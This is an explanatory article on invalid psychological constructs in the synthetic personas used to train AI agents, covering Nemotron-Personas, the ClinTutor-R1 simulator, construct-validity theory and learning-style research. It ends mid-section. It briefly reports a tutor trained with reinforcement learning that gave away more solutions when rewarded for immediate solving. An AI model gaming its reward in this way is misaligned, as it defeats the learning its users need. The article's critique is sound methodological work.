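# Invalid psychological constructs in the synthetic personas used to train AI agents

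## Simulated users and how AI agents are trained on them

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a person so that developers can train or test an AI agent on it. The agent might be a tutor, a sales assistant, or a system on which medical students practise interviews. Most simulated users today are large language models (LLMs), which have learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A developer gives the model a description of a person and tells it to answer as that person would.

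The description of a simulated user can be very short. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "you are a 30-year-old man", which could describe a range of users because the model infers whatever the prompt leaves open. In the paper's illustration, the man becomes a serious athlete when he talks to a health coach who uses technical language, and a less active person when the coach speaks in general terms.

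Simulated users are older than LLMs. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes early ones that held a goal, such as booking a table, and updated it each turn using hand-written rules. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes early simulated students whose builders had to anticipate and catalogue every error a pupil might make. It also cites Käser and Alexandron's review of work from 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half of the studies of simulated learners offered no formal validation. LLMs removed most of the work of writing rules, but builders still have to check whether simulated pupils resemble real ones, and that step is easier to skip when simulation takes little effort.

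### What a persona specification contains

The persona specification is the set of written fields and instructions that define the character a simulated user plays, together with any library or prompt that generates them. It may include demographic facts, a state of knowledge, character traits and directions on how to behave. Few specifications cover all of these equally. *Student Development Agent* (2025) compares student simulators, one of which describes a pupil only by the task and the concepts the pupil has mastered, while another adds demographics, psychological traits, motivation and self-reported learning difficulties.

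*Learning to Prompt* (2026), a study of high-school tutoring, has a fairly typical design. It uses three kinds of simulated learner (motivated, mediocre and unmotivated) so that the tutoring system does not adapt to a single type of user. An LLM summarised the writing style in samples of real students' chats, and these summaries form part of the simulated student's instructions. An "inner monologue" keeps adding new constraints during the conversation, because LLMs playing teenagers are otherwise wordy and rather predictable.

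NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes a public collection of synthetic people in which a personality label can influence many other parts of a persona. The chipmaker's pipeline first draws a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with limits at 20 and 80. The pipeline sorts each score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and adds a stock description, such as "strongly prefers routine and the familiar" for very low openness. A statistical model built on census and administrative data then supplies age, education, occupation and place. From all this, an LLM writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and is instructed to make them reflect the personality profile. A second LLM call produces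 nine descriptions of the person, including how he or she handles money and behaves as a patient.

Once a trait has shaped a persona's hobbies and career plans, an auditor can no longer remove it by deleting its field. Mistakes in the trait's label also affect the rest of the persona. In NVIDIA's worked example, an openness score of 67 is labeled "high", although the company's table defines 65 and above as "very high". An agreeableness score of 55 is labeled "average", although the table defines it as "high". These may only be errors in the documentation. But the LLM writes the persona from the description, not the score, so someone reading the finished persona couldn't detect a wrong label.

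### Why developers use them

Studies with real users are slow and expensive. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe *MatrAIx*, a large project for testing digital products on simulated people. They note that a human study may need weeks for recruitment, scheduling and data collection, while simulated trials running in parallel can return first results within hours. Developers can also test the same simulated cohort again after every change to the product, whereas human volunteers would soon tire of repeated tests.

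According to *StudentSim* (2026), an AI tutor in training has to meet students with different starting points and see how each responds to different teaching. Few schools could supply enough students for this. Privacy is another reason to use simulated users. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists lower privacy, liability and ethical risks among the benefits of simulated students, and NVIDIA's release note *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) presents the American part of the collection as a privacy-safe alternative to text scraped from the web.

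Li and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulated population can still be useful, provided it is diverse, because it can expose failures before a product reaches the public. This defence is reasonable for stress tests, where an unrealistic persona mostly wastes some time, but weaker for training, where the agent changes to suit the simulated users.

### How simulated users enter training and testing

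In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer collects examples of good conversations and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce similar replies. Simulated users help produce these examples. One LLM plays the user and another plays the agent. The developer discards the conversations that fail some check, and the new agent learns to imitate the agent's side of the rest. NVIDIA used such a pair of models to make tool-use conversations for its Nemotron 3 Super model, basing each simulated user on a persona from the American collection. Personas can also shape training data without a dialogue. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on the software used to create the collection, reports that the research institute Ai2 used the American personas to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each fine-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 Think model.

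In **reinforcement learning**, the agent talks with the simulated user instead of copying finished examples. A procedure scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes the replies that led to high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the agent learns to do whatever earns reward, whether or not the developer intended it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders existing methods by the complexity of the simulated user, from cooperative users with a simple task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. The rewards also become more complex, from a plain signal of task success to separate models trained to score the agent's behavior.

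The simulated user may supply the reward as well as the conversation. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Scarlatos and colleagues that chooses between tutor replies partly by using a model of the student to predict how likely the student is to answer the next question correctly. Training on such preferences is closely related to reinforcement learning. The model's assumptions about how people learn become part of what the tutor is trained to achieve. The survey also reports that when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with simulated students, putting more weight on students solving the problem immediately led the tutor to give away more solutions.

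An **LLM judge** is a language model that scores an agent's replies against a list of criteria. Developers use the scores to compare versions of an agent, and can also use them as rewards in training. Adak and colleagues note that LLM judges do not reproduce human ratings on every dimension of teaching.

Li and colleagues checked two judges against people on a related task, rating how well software had extracted personas from real profiles. The judges came within one point of the average human score in 79.2% and 93.8% of comparisons. This test is lenient because the human average was 4.135 on a five-point scale, so a judge that gave every persona a 4 might also have done well.

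Adak and colleagues also warn of circularity between simulator and judge. Suppose a persona's author believes that some pupils learn only from pictures, and the judge's criteria reward tutors who adapt to such pupils. The simulated pupil and the judge will then agree, with no real pupil to prove them wrong.

### Labels that sound right and name nothing

A construct is an attribute, such as extraversion or anxiety, that psychologists infer from behavior or answers because they can't observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score or label as that attribute and using it as proposed. An LLM trained on many descriptions of how Scorpios behave can play one fluently and consistently throughout a long conversation. Its performance reflects those descriptions, which people could have written even if no such personality type existed.

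A simulator's skill at playing a persona is therefore not evidence that the persona is valid. Li and colleagues ran 400 controlled trials with ten behavioral attributes, and their simulated users showed or correctly withheld the assigned behavior in 366 of them, or 91.5%. This is useful for anyone who wants a simulator to follow instructions, but a simulator that follows a sound specification so closely will presumably follow a mistaken one too.

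Suppose a company trains a fractions tutor on a thousand simulated pupils, a third of whom have the line "visual learner: understands only from pictures" in their specification. These pupils say they are lost when the tutor explains a step in words, but solve the problem once it draws a pizza. Because the reward counts solved problems, the tutor learns to give almost nothing but diagrams to any pupil who mentions being a visual learner. Later, a real girl tells the tutor she is a visual learner because a teacher once told her so, but she needs practice in writing out the steps. The tutor's training reinforced the use of diagrams for pupils like her thousands of times, but only because the company had written that line into the personas.

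### How common persona-based simulation has become

Persona collections have grown very quickly. *PersonaEval* (2026) traces this growth from PersonaChat, a set of small hand-written profiles published in 2018, to synthetic collections of millions or billions. The best known of the large collections is PersonaHub, which Ge and colleagues derived from web text in 2024 and presented in a paper with the figure 1,000,000,000 in its title. Li and colleagues' collection is larger, with 8.3 billion records described on 1,290 dimensions, though the set they release to researchers has about one million. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 profiles from 177 countries, which remained after an LLM judge and a near-duplicate filter removed other candidates.

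A "persona" in these totals is not always a separate person. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains that the Korean part of Nemotron-Personas has one million records with seven descriptions each, which NVIDIA counts as seven million personas. The American part also has one million records and is advertised as having six million personas. How widely the collection is used is a better sign of its reach. By August 2026, Nemotron-Personas covered ten regions and had 410,000 downloads, according to *NeMo Data Designer*, and NVIDIA uses it in training data for general chat, tool use and safety.

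*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) describes how personas began as stand-ins for survey respondents and test users and now also shape the data and feedback developers use to build AI models.

The same paper questions the belief that a richer persona behaves more like a person, which encourages developers to add psychological fields. It compares personas that gave only age and gender with detailed customer profiles on marketing prediction tasks. The plain personas were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for LLM-generated profiles and 50.7% for expert-defined ones. This result covers one kind of task, but it weakens the case for adding a trait because it makes the character more vivid.

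Adak and colleagues call student simulation "the environment most training and evaluation pipelines run on", but only 14 of the 88 tutoring studies they coded used it. Ten of the 88 measured learning in real people. Adak and colleagues do not present their sample as representative of the whole field.

Nobody seems to know how often persona specifications contain contested constructs. In the most relevant review, *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) read 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from 2023 to 2025. They counted gender in 25 studies, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17, and found that 22 discussed whether their personas were representative. They did not count psychological attributes, although one of their sample personas has "Openness: Extremely High". A third of the studies reused existing datasets without modification, so one doubtful field in a popular dataset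 could appear in many studies.

Audits of the big collections are worthwhile, but they have the same gap. They compare personas with population statistics, which cannot show whether a personality type exists. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* compares the Korean personas with official figures for sex, age and province. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) checks whether attributes combine as they do in Korean society, for instance whether men and women cluster in different occupations.

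The remaining evidence is a handful of examples and one rough ranking. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types, because its four either-or scales are easier to use and evaluate than the Big Five. The paper acknowledges criticism of the indicator's reliability and validity. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues judge Myers-Briggs types less common in simulated students than the Big Five, but give no figures. Li and colleagues put 210 of their 1,290 dimensions, about one in six, under psychology. That heading includes values and attitudes to risk, and the count doesn't show how many of the 210 are contested.

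Searching for suspect terms would not give a reliable count of invalid constructs, because the same term can have different meanings. *StudentSim* lists "learning styles" among the differences a tutor must notice, and Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues include them among the things developers write directly into prompts. Some authors use the phrase to mean the supposed visual and auditory types, while others mean only that some students take notes and some do not. To tell which meaning applies, a reader has to check the simulated student's instructions in the specification.

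## Finding and grading the psychological claims in a persona

When the term "learning style" appears in a persona specification, an auditor has to find out what the developers meant by it. ClinTutor-R1, an AI tutor for medical students, is a good first case because its developers published the instructions that generated its personas. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system modeled on ward rounds, where an experienced doctor questions several trainees at once about a patient.

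### The personas behind ClinTutor-R1

The tutor practises in a simulator with 300 student personas and 300 patient personas, which an LLM wrote from menus of traits. Each student persona combines a level of knowledge, strengths and weaknesses, a learning style and a role in the team, such as "The Silent Observer". Each patient persona combines an occupation, a level of medical knowledge, an attitude to doctors and a "core personality archetype".

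The menu has four learning styles. A "guidance-dependent" student feels lost without clear instructions from the teacher. A "bold-hypothesizer" jumps to a conclusion from a few clues, whereas a "cautious-verifier" wants all the information first. A "data-driven" student trusts lab results and may doubt what patients report. These are psychological claims, and He and colleagues give no source for them. Research on sensory styles can't settle whether they are sound, because none of them is a sensory type such as visual or auditory.

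The six patient archetypes include an anxious worrier, a stoic, an optimist and "The Dramatizer", who exaggerates symptoms, has large mood swings and wants to be the center of attention. The medical facts are in a separate script, so the same elbow injury can belong to an optimist in one simulation and a dramatizer in the next.

Each simulation starts with randomly drawn students and a patient persona that fits the case. The students report what they think, the tutor replies with a guiding question, and the students then question the patient or an expert model. He and colleagues used this simulator to make ClinTeach, a set of 48,484 teaching dialogues. About two thirds have a single turn, and the rest have three students and at most five turns. They fine-tuned a small open model on these dialogues and then trained it with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which an LLM judge scored its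 replies for structure, quality of analysis and clinical safety. A reply with a serious safety or format failure received a penalty of −15 in place of its whole score.

Before each reply, the tutor writes an analysis of every student, and the judge rewards the analysis for accuracy and insight. Under its instructions, the tutor must consider whether a student's thinking "aligns with their personal profile", but the profiles are not among the inputs listed there for each turn (the case, the teaching steps, the conversation so far and the students' latest analyses). An auditor would need the code or the training logs to find out whether the profiles reach the tutor or the judge some other way. If they do, training can reward the tutor directly for recognising a label; otherwise, the tutor can learn only from the behavior that the label produced.

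When He and colleagues removed the analysis rewards, the tutor's score for managing several students fell from 8.41 to 7.45 out of 10 on one test set.

### What the ratings measured

Three experts in medical education rated 100 of the tutor's dialogues for teaching strategy, group management, and professionalism and safety. ClinTutor-R1 averaged 8.73 out of 10, compared with 8.41 for OpenAI's o3 and 6.38 for the small model before the extra training. In an online demo, 200 medical students also tried the tutor. They gave it 8.61 on average and o3 8.42, although they found o3 slightly better to interact with.

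These teaching ratings are good for a small model, but students can enjoy a lesson and recommend it without learning much from it. The study reports no test of what they knew before and after, and He and colleagues acknowledge that measuring lasting gains will take longer trials.

One experiment with ClinTutor-R1 comes closer to measuring learning. In 300 cases, the researchers planted an error in one simulated student's instructions and counted how often that student admitted the mistake and corrected it in the next turn. With ClinTutor-R1, the student did so 88.5% of the time. However, this figure depends partly on how readily a language model playing a student accepts correction, which may differ from how readily a tired trainee does.

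None of these tests concerns the personas themselves. He and colleagues retrained or reran the system without various parts, including the patient, the fact-checking model and individual rewards. They don't report testing a version without the learning styles or the archetypes, or comparing the personas with real students or patients. The high ratings therefore don't show whether the labels helped the tutor, harmed it or made no difference.

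### Five claims in one label

A label such as "guidance-dependent" can carry up to five separate claims about real people:

- **Existence.** There is such an attribute, and people differ in it.
- **Stability.** A person who has it today will still have it next month, and with a different patient.
- **Measurement.** Someone can tell who has it and who does not.
- **Prediction.** People who have it behave differently from people who don't, for example by stalling when the teacher stays silent.
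- **Matching rule.** People who have it do better when the agent treats them in a particular way.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A person's star sign never changes, and a birth certificate is enough to establish it, so it is stable and measurable, but a tutor couldn't use it to predict how the person behaves. The matching rule also needs its own evidence. Medical students might differ reliably in how much guidance they like, and show that preference in everything they do, yet all learn more when left to struggle for a while.

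Measurement matters even though the developer assigns the persona's label, because a trained agent has to decide which real users resemble the simulated ones. If no method can identify the guidance-dependent students in a real class, the tutor will have to guess, and it will apply what it learned about them to the wrong students.

An auditor needs to split "The Dramatizer" before reaching the five claims, because its definition has three parts: exaggeration, mood swings and a wish for attention. Calling this a type implies that the three tend to occur together. The wish for attention is a motive, so nobody can observe it directly. Exaggeration has a clear meaning in the simulator, where the script sets how bad the injury is, but a doctor on a real ward has no script and may mistake severe pain for exaggeration.

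Some claims do not appear in any persona field. The instructions for generating students call for traits that fit together logically, and include the example that a bold-hypothesizer probably lacks thoroughness. This is a claim about how two attributes correlate in real trainees. It may well be true, but an auditor who read only the list of fields would miss it because it appears in an instruction about consistency.

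An inventory of the main entries might look like this:

| Entry in the instructions | Claims it contains | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | Existence, prediction and a matching rule: junior students need step-by-step guidance | Whether the label changes as the student learns |
| "Guidance-dependent" | Existence and prediction; the word "style" suggests stability | Whether it differs from simply knowing little |
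| "Cautious-verifier" | Existence and prediction; again, "style" suggests stability | Whether the same trainee is cautious in every kind of case |
| "The Dramatizer" | Existence of a type with three features, and prediction | Whether the features occur together, and who decides what counts as exaggeration |
| Bold-hypothesizers tend to lack thoroughness | A correlation between two attributes | Whether anyone has found it in real trainees |

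Readers can't use the simulated conversations to answer the questions in the last column, because He and colleagues instruct each simulated student to follow its learning style and make its whole analysis directly reflect its profile.

### The same words with a different meaning

The definition of "guidance-dependent" makes a fairly weak claim. It describes how a student feels without instructions, but not what a teacher should do about it. One of the personas He and colleagues print is James, a first-year student with this learning style. His prompt includes the claim that he needs "clear, step-by-step guidance from the teacher", which is a claim about treatment.

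The stronger wording may come from James's level rather than his learning style. He is also a "Beginner", and the definition of that level uses almost the same phrase about step-by-step guidance. The source matters because a good tutor will withdraw guidance from a beginner as he learns, but might go on giving it for years if he needs it because of his style. Once the LLM has merged both fields into one paragraph, readers can't tell which was meant.

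The same term can differ even more in meaning between systems. In ClinTutor-R1, a learning style is a habit of clinical reasoning, while for the imaginary fractions tutor it was a fixed sensory type with a rule for how to teach students of that type.

Psychologists faced this problem long before simulated users existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine two people who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault on others, while the other also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that anyone who proposes a test must explain the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

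An auditor of a persona library should read the field definitions, the prompt that generated the personas, a sample of finished personas, and the agent's instructions and reward criteria. The instructions and reward criteria are easy to overlook. None of ClinTutor-R1's four learning-style definitions includes a rule for matching teaching to a student's style, but a reward for tailoring replies to each student could still teach the tutor to do this.

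### Evidence for a construct

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed property of a test and expressed it as a statistic, such as how closely the test's scores agreed with another measure. This works well enough when the test is meant to predict a clear outcome. An employer who picks workers with a block-moving test can compare their scores with their later output, without needing to know what the test measures. But for an attribute such as anxiety or dependence on guidance, no single outcome would be accepted by everyone as the standard for checking the scores.

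In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of these laws must lead to observable predictions, or the construct is not admissible in science, however sensible it sounds.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" illustrates the method with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or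 social class. These results make ambition look like a poor explanation and greatly strengthen the case for anxiety.

"Guidance-dependent" would need to be tested in the same way. Students who score high on it should ask for instructions more often and get stuck more when they receive none, across different teachers and cases. The obvious alternative explanation is lack of knowledge, because almost anyone feels lost in an unfamiliar subject. A study would therefore have to compare students with equal knowledge.

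This approach also explains why the five claims need separate grades. Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Their example is the Rorschach inkblot test, from which psychologists drew many different conclusions about a patient. Confirming some of these conclusions was no reason to accept the others, which might still be wrong.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. A researcher may revise the theory, but then has to test the new version on fresh data. For example, if "cautious-verifiers" order no more tests than other trainees, the developer might reply that the label refers to private doubts. That would be a new claim, and the old data couldn't support it. Until there is good evidence, the burden of proof is on the test. Cronbach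 and Meehl would allow an unproven test as a source of suggestions, but not as the basis for a final decision.

Their standard is less strict about what counts as success. High scorers on one personality scale they discuss included hunters who had carelessly shot someone and, in another study, professional actors. They took both results as support because clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted them. A skeptic might object that a theory loose enough to cover both groups could cover almost anyone. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) objects that it is still unclear which criteria a measure must meet to have construct validity. It adds that a finding can replicate perfectly and still be false if its measures lack validity.

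### Reliability, and agreement between different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a more definite procedure, which starts from the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, such as giving the same questionnaire twice. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The difference is one of degree, but it helps catch the common mistake of mistaking reliability for validity. A questionnaire on learning style may give almost the same result every week because people remember what they ticked.

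Cronbach and Meehl point out that a score's stability over time can count for or against a construct, depending on the theory. A mood test whose scores never changed would be suspect, and so would a "Beginner" label that stayed the same through three years of medical school.

Campbell and Fiske ask for two kinds of evidence. **Convergent validity** means that different methods of measuring one trait agree. **Discriminant validity** means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Failing the second requirement can be enough to invalidate a test. In a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, R. L. Thorndike found that the test's parts correlated with tests of general mental alertness about as highly as with one another. The test therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

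To check both kinds of validity, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and sets out all the correlations in a matrix. Suppose a medical school measures guidance dependence and caution in its students, first with a questionnaire and then through observers on the ward. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Dependence, questionnaire | Caution, questionnaire | Dependence, observers | Caution, observers |
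|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, questionnaire | 0.70 | | | |
| Caution, questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.70 | | |
| Dependence, observers | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.70 | |
| Caution, observers | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The figures of 0.70 are reliabilities, the agreement of each measure with a repetition of itself. Anyone who saw only these might think the measures decent. Campbell and Fiske's four checks give a different picture:

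1. The same trait measured by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here the figure is 0.15. With 200 students this would pass the usual test of statistical significance, so "significant" is not much of a recommendation.
2. That figure should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. It is, since 0.15 exceeds 0.00.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It is far lower, at 0.15 against 0.55.
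4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, so a real study should include more.

A simple model separates the trait's contribution to the scores from the method's. Each score is the sum of three independent parts, due to the trait, the method and random error, and has a total variance of 1. If the two traits are also unrelated, as are the two methods, which fits the zeros in the table, then two scores that share only the trait correlate at 0.15, the trait's share of the variance. Two that share only the method correlate at 0.55, the method's share. Repeated measurements share both, so the reliability is 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.70. The remaining 0.30 is error. The method therefore accounts for almost four times as much of the variance as the trait does.

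This would be nearly useless to a tutor. If each method split the class into a more dependent half and a less dependent half, the two methods would put a student in the same half about 55% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores, compared with 50% by chance.

Data from real people can look just as bad. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, then took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. For the same trait, the two methods correlated only 0.10 to 0.16. The children's ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78, presumably because they gave classmates they liked good marks for everything. Campbell and Fiske call this "almost total invalidity", though the word-association test was also unreliable, which would have lowered its agreement with the ratings.

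Campbell and Fiske's best example suggests what an auditor can reasonably ask for. In it, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness but 0.14 for "unshakable poise". Campbell and Fiske thought this typical of the best that trait ratings could then achieve. An auditor who required correlations of 0.9 would have rejected every trait, including assertiveness. If the auditor had instead approved the whole questionnaire because assertiveness did well, poise would have been accepted too.

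Low agreement between two methods of measuring a trait does not prove that the trait is imaginary. Both methods may be poor, one may measure something else, or the supposed trait may be several habits that depend on the situation. High agreement can also mislead if the methods are not independent. Suppose a developer gives a simulated student a questionnaire, has an LLM judge rate the same student's conversations, and finds that the results agree. The two methods are not independent, because both results depend on the same written persona and perhaps on the same language model.

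### The dispute over existence and consequences

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, a pattern of correlations is at most a clue to validity, and a test of something that doesn't exist is invalid however well it predicts outcomes.

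Borsboom (2006) applies similar reasoning to personality research. Statistical analyses of many personality scores often produce five groups, which some psychologists have treated as biological tendencies that cause behavior. Borsboom objects that the usual technique, principal components analysis, can't justify this because it builds its components out of the scores and can't show that anything behind the scores produced them. The five groups may still be a useful summary, but a persona prompt in which someone spends recklessly *because of* low conscientiousness makes a causal claim that the summary doesn't support.

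Cronbach and Meehl claim less about whether a construct exists, holding that researchers can adopt one but never show it to be correct. This suits a young science, in which researchers need to use a term like "anxiety" before they know exactly what it is, but it also means a construct can remain in use for a long time with weak support. Borsboom and colleagues avoid this problem by defining plainly what would have to be true. However, an auditor who required proof that a construct exists would have to reject most of psychology as well as learning styles.

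Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity more broadly, as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Measures mainly go wrong by leaving out important parts of the construct or by picking up something irrelevant. A science test with difficult wording has the second fault, because poor readers get low marks for science they know. A "guidance-dependent" label that really records shyness would have the same fault.

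Messick also counts the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) distinguish what validity means from how researchers can find out whether a test is valid, and both of these from the ethical question of when to use it. Suppose a tutor correctly identifies its weakest students and gives them only easy work, so they never catch up. Borsboom and colleagues could call this a valid measurement used badly, while Messick would examine the harm as part of validation.

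In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Messick separates harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows from an accurate one, and treats the second as a matter of social policy. Shepard (2016) argues that validation should focus on particular uses. Shepard also criticises Messick's grid, which sorted aspects of validity into separate boxes, because it led people to split things that belong together.

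An auditor does not have to settle the dispute over the word "validity". Whichever definition is right, a tutor that sorts students by a label needs evidence that the label fits them and that the different treatment helps. The auditor can grade existence and the matching rule separately without deciding which of them should be called validity. The dispute matters more when a label predicts behavior but nobody knows why. The label could then pass on prediction and remain untested on existence, and the persona should describe the behavior without inventing a cause.

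### Grading the claims

Five grades are enough for most audits: *supported*, *mixed*, *untested*, *contradicted* and *not claimed*. "Untested" means nobody has tested the claim properly. "Contradicted" means good studies found the opposite, or found no effect where the claim required a clear one. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because excellent stability can't make up for a failed matching rule.

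The label "guidance-dependent" is untested on existence, stability, measurement and prediction, based on the evidence in He and colleagues' paper. The matching rule is "not claimed" in the definition and untested in James's prompt. A developer could still reasonably use the label in a stress test, to see whether the tutor copes with a student who keeps asking what to do next. The developer would need much better evidence to reward the tutor for treating such students as a separate kind of learner.

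All the questions in the table are about real people. "Contradicted" requires sound studies of the kind that could have supported the claim.

| Claim | Question | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Do people differ in this attribute, and does it cause the behavior? | Several independent lines of evidence; changing the attribute changes the behavior | The supposed features do not occur together, or something simpler explains them | A familiar name, a statistical cluster or a convincing simulated user |
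| Stability | Does the attribute last as long, and across as many situations, as the use requires? | Repeated measurements at different times and on different tasks | People change category on a retest or a new task | A simulated user that stays in character |
| Measurement | Can independent methods identify the same people? | Different methods agree on the trait, and agree less on other traits | Scores mostly reflect the method | High reliability of one questionnaire |
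| Prediction | Does the label forecast behavior better than simpler facts, such as how much the person knows? | Correct forecasts for new people and new situations | Forecasts no better than those made without the label | Behavior that the definition or prompt already contains |
| Matching rule | Do people with the label do better when the agent treats them as the label suggests? | Random assignment to treatments and a crossover interaction, in which each group does best with a different method | The same treatment works best for everyone | Preferences, satisfaction ratings or gains by simulated users |

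## What the evidence on learning styles shows

Most claims about the label "guidance-dependent" are untested because hardly anyone has studied it. But there are several thousand articles on learning styles, and the auditor has to work out which of them bear on which claim. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier review that described 71 different schemes, a list not presented as complete.

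People who say that learning styles exist may be making any of three claims. The first is that people have preferences about how they study, which is true. The second is that these preferences divide people into stable types, which has weak support at best. The third, the matching rule, is that people learn more when the teaching fits their type. This is the claim a tutor would act on.

### Three common models

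The best-known model is VAK, which sorts people into visual, auditory and kinesthetic ("hands-on") learners, usually by asking them what they prefer. VARK adds a fourth group, who learn best by reading and writing. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) describes the model's matching rule as pictures for visual learners, speech for auditory learners, and activities for kinesthetic ones.

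Kolb's model has two dimensions, one running from concrete experience to abstract ideas and the other from active experimentation to reflection. Combining them gives four types: divergers (concrete and reflective), assimilators (abstract and reflective), convergers (abstract and active) and accommodators (concrete and active).

Richard Felder, a chemical engineer, and Linda Silverman, a psychologist, published a third model in 1988 for use with engineering students. PACE, an AI mathematics tutor, borrowed it for its simulated students. Felder and Spurlin (2005), in *Applications, Reliability and Validity of the Index of Learning Styles*, set out its four scales:

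- sensing (facts and procedures) or intuitive (theories and meanings)
- visual (pictures and diagrams) or verbal (written and spoken words)
- active (trying things out) or reflective (thinking them through)
- sequential (small steps) or global (large leaps)

"Visual" can mean different things in different learning-style models. Many experiments on visual and auditory learners treat reading as the visual lesson. In *Richard Felder's Responses to Frequently Asked Questions about the ILS*, Felder classes written words as verbal, like speech, because the brain generally converts them into their spoken equivalents. A simulated "visual learner" who asks for everything in writing would be a verbal learner in Felder's model.

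### Preferences are real, types are doubtful

Pashler and colleagues accept that people have somewhat stable study preferences. These preferences also predict some behavior. In a study by Massa and Mayer, students' answers about words and pictures correlated with the kind of help they chose during an electronics lesson. But the preferences were barely related to the students' measured abilities, so someone who likes diagrams may be no better than average at using them.

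The questionnaire for the Felder-Silverman model, the Index of Learning Styles, has 44 questions, 11 for each of its four scales. Felder and Spurlin report that when 46 students took it twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated between 0.73 and 0.87, depending on the scale. The correlations were lower, between 0.51 and 0.68, for 124 students who took it eight months apart. These are respectable figures for a short questionnaire. Felkel and Gosky, in *A Study of Reliability and Validity of the Felder-Soloman Index*, also found the questionnaire reasonably reliable when business students took it at the start and end of a semester.

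People's answers to the questions within each scale are less consistent. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more consistent. Across four studies, alpha ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Felder and Spurlin set the minimum at 0.5, lower than the 0.75 they would require for an achievement test, because preferences depend on the situation. That's a fair argument, but it also weakens the case for giving a student one label for all situations.

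The questionnaire's structure roughly matches the model's predictions. Three scales are nearly independent, but the sequential/global scale correlates between 0.32 and 0.55 with the sensing/intuitive scale. Felder and Spurlin expected some overlap, since people who think in large leaps seem more likely to be intuitive than sensing. Scores also differ plausibly between groups. In a Brazilian sample, 79% of science students came out as visual, compared with 39% of humanities students. These results suggest that the questionnaire records something real about people's tastes or interests. But most of the evidence comes from people describing themselves, so it would not meet Campbell and Fiske's requirement that very different methods agree.

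None of the evidence shows that people fall into types. Each scale labels students by the majority of their 11 answers. A student with six "active" answers is labelled active and one with five is labelled reflective, so a single changed answer can switch the label. Close scores are common. Among one year's engineering students at Ryerson University in Canada, 58% had only a mild preference on the active-reflective scale. Felder and Spurlin expect students with mild preferences to shift readily between categories, and say that the scales are continuous.

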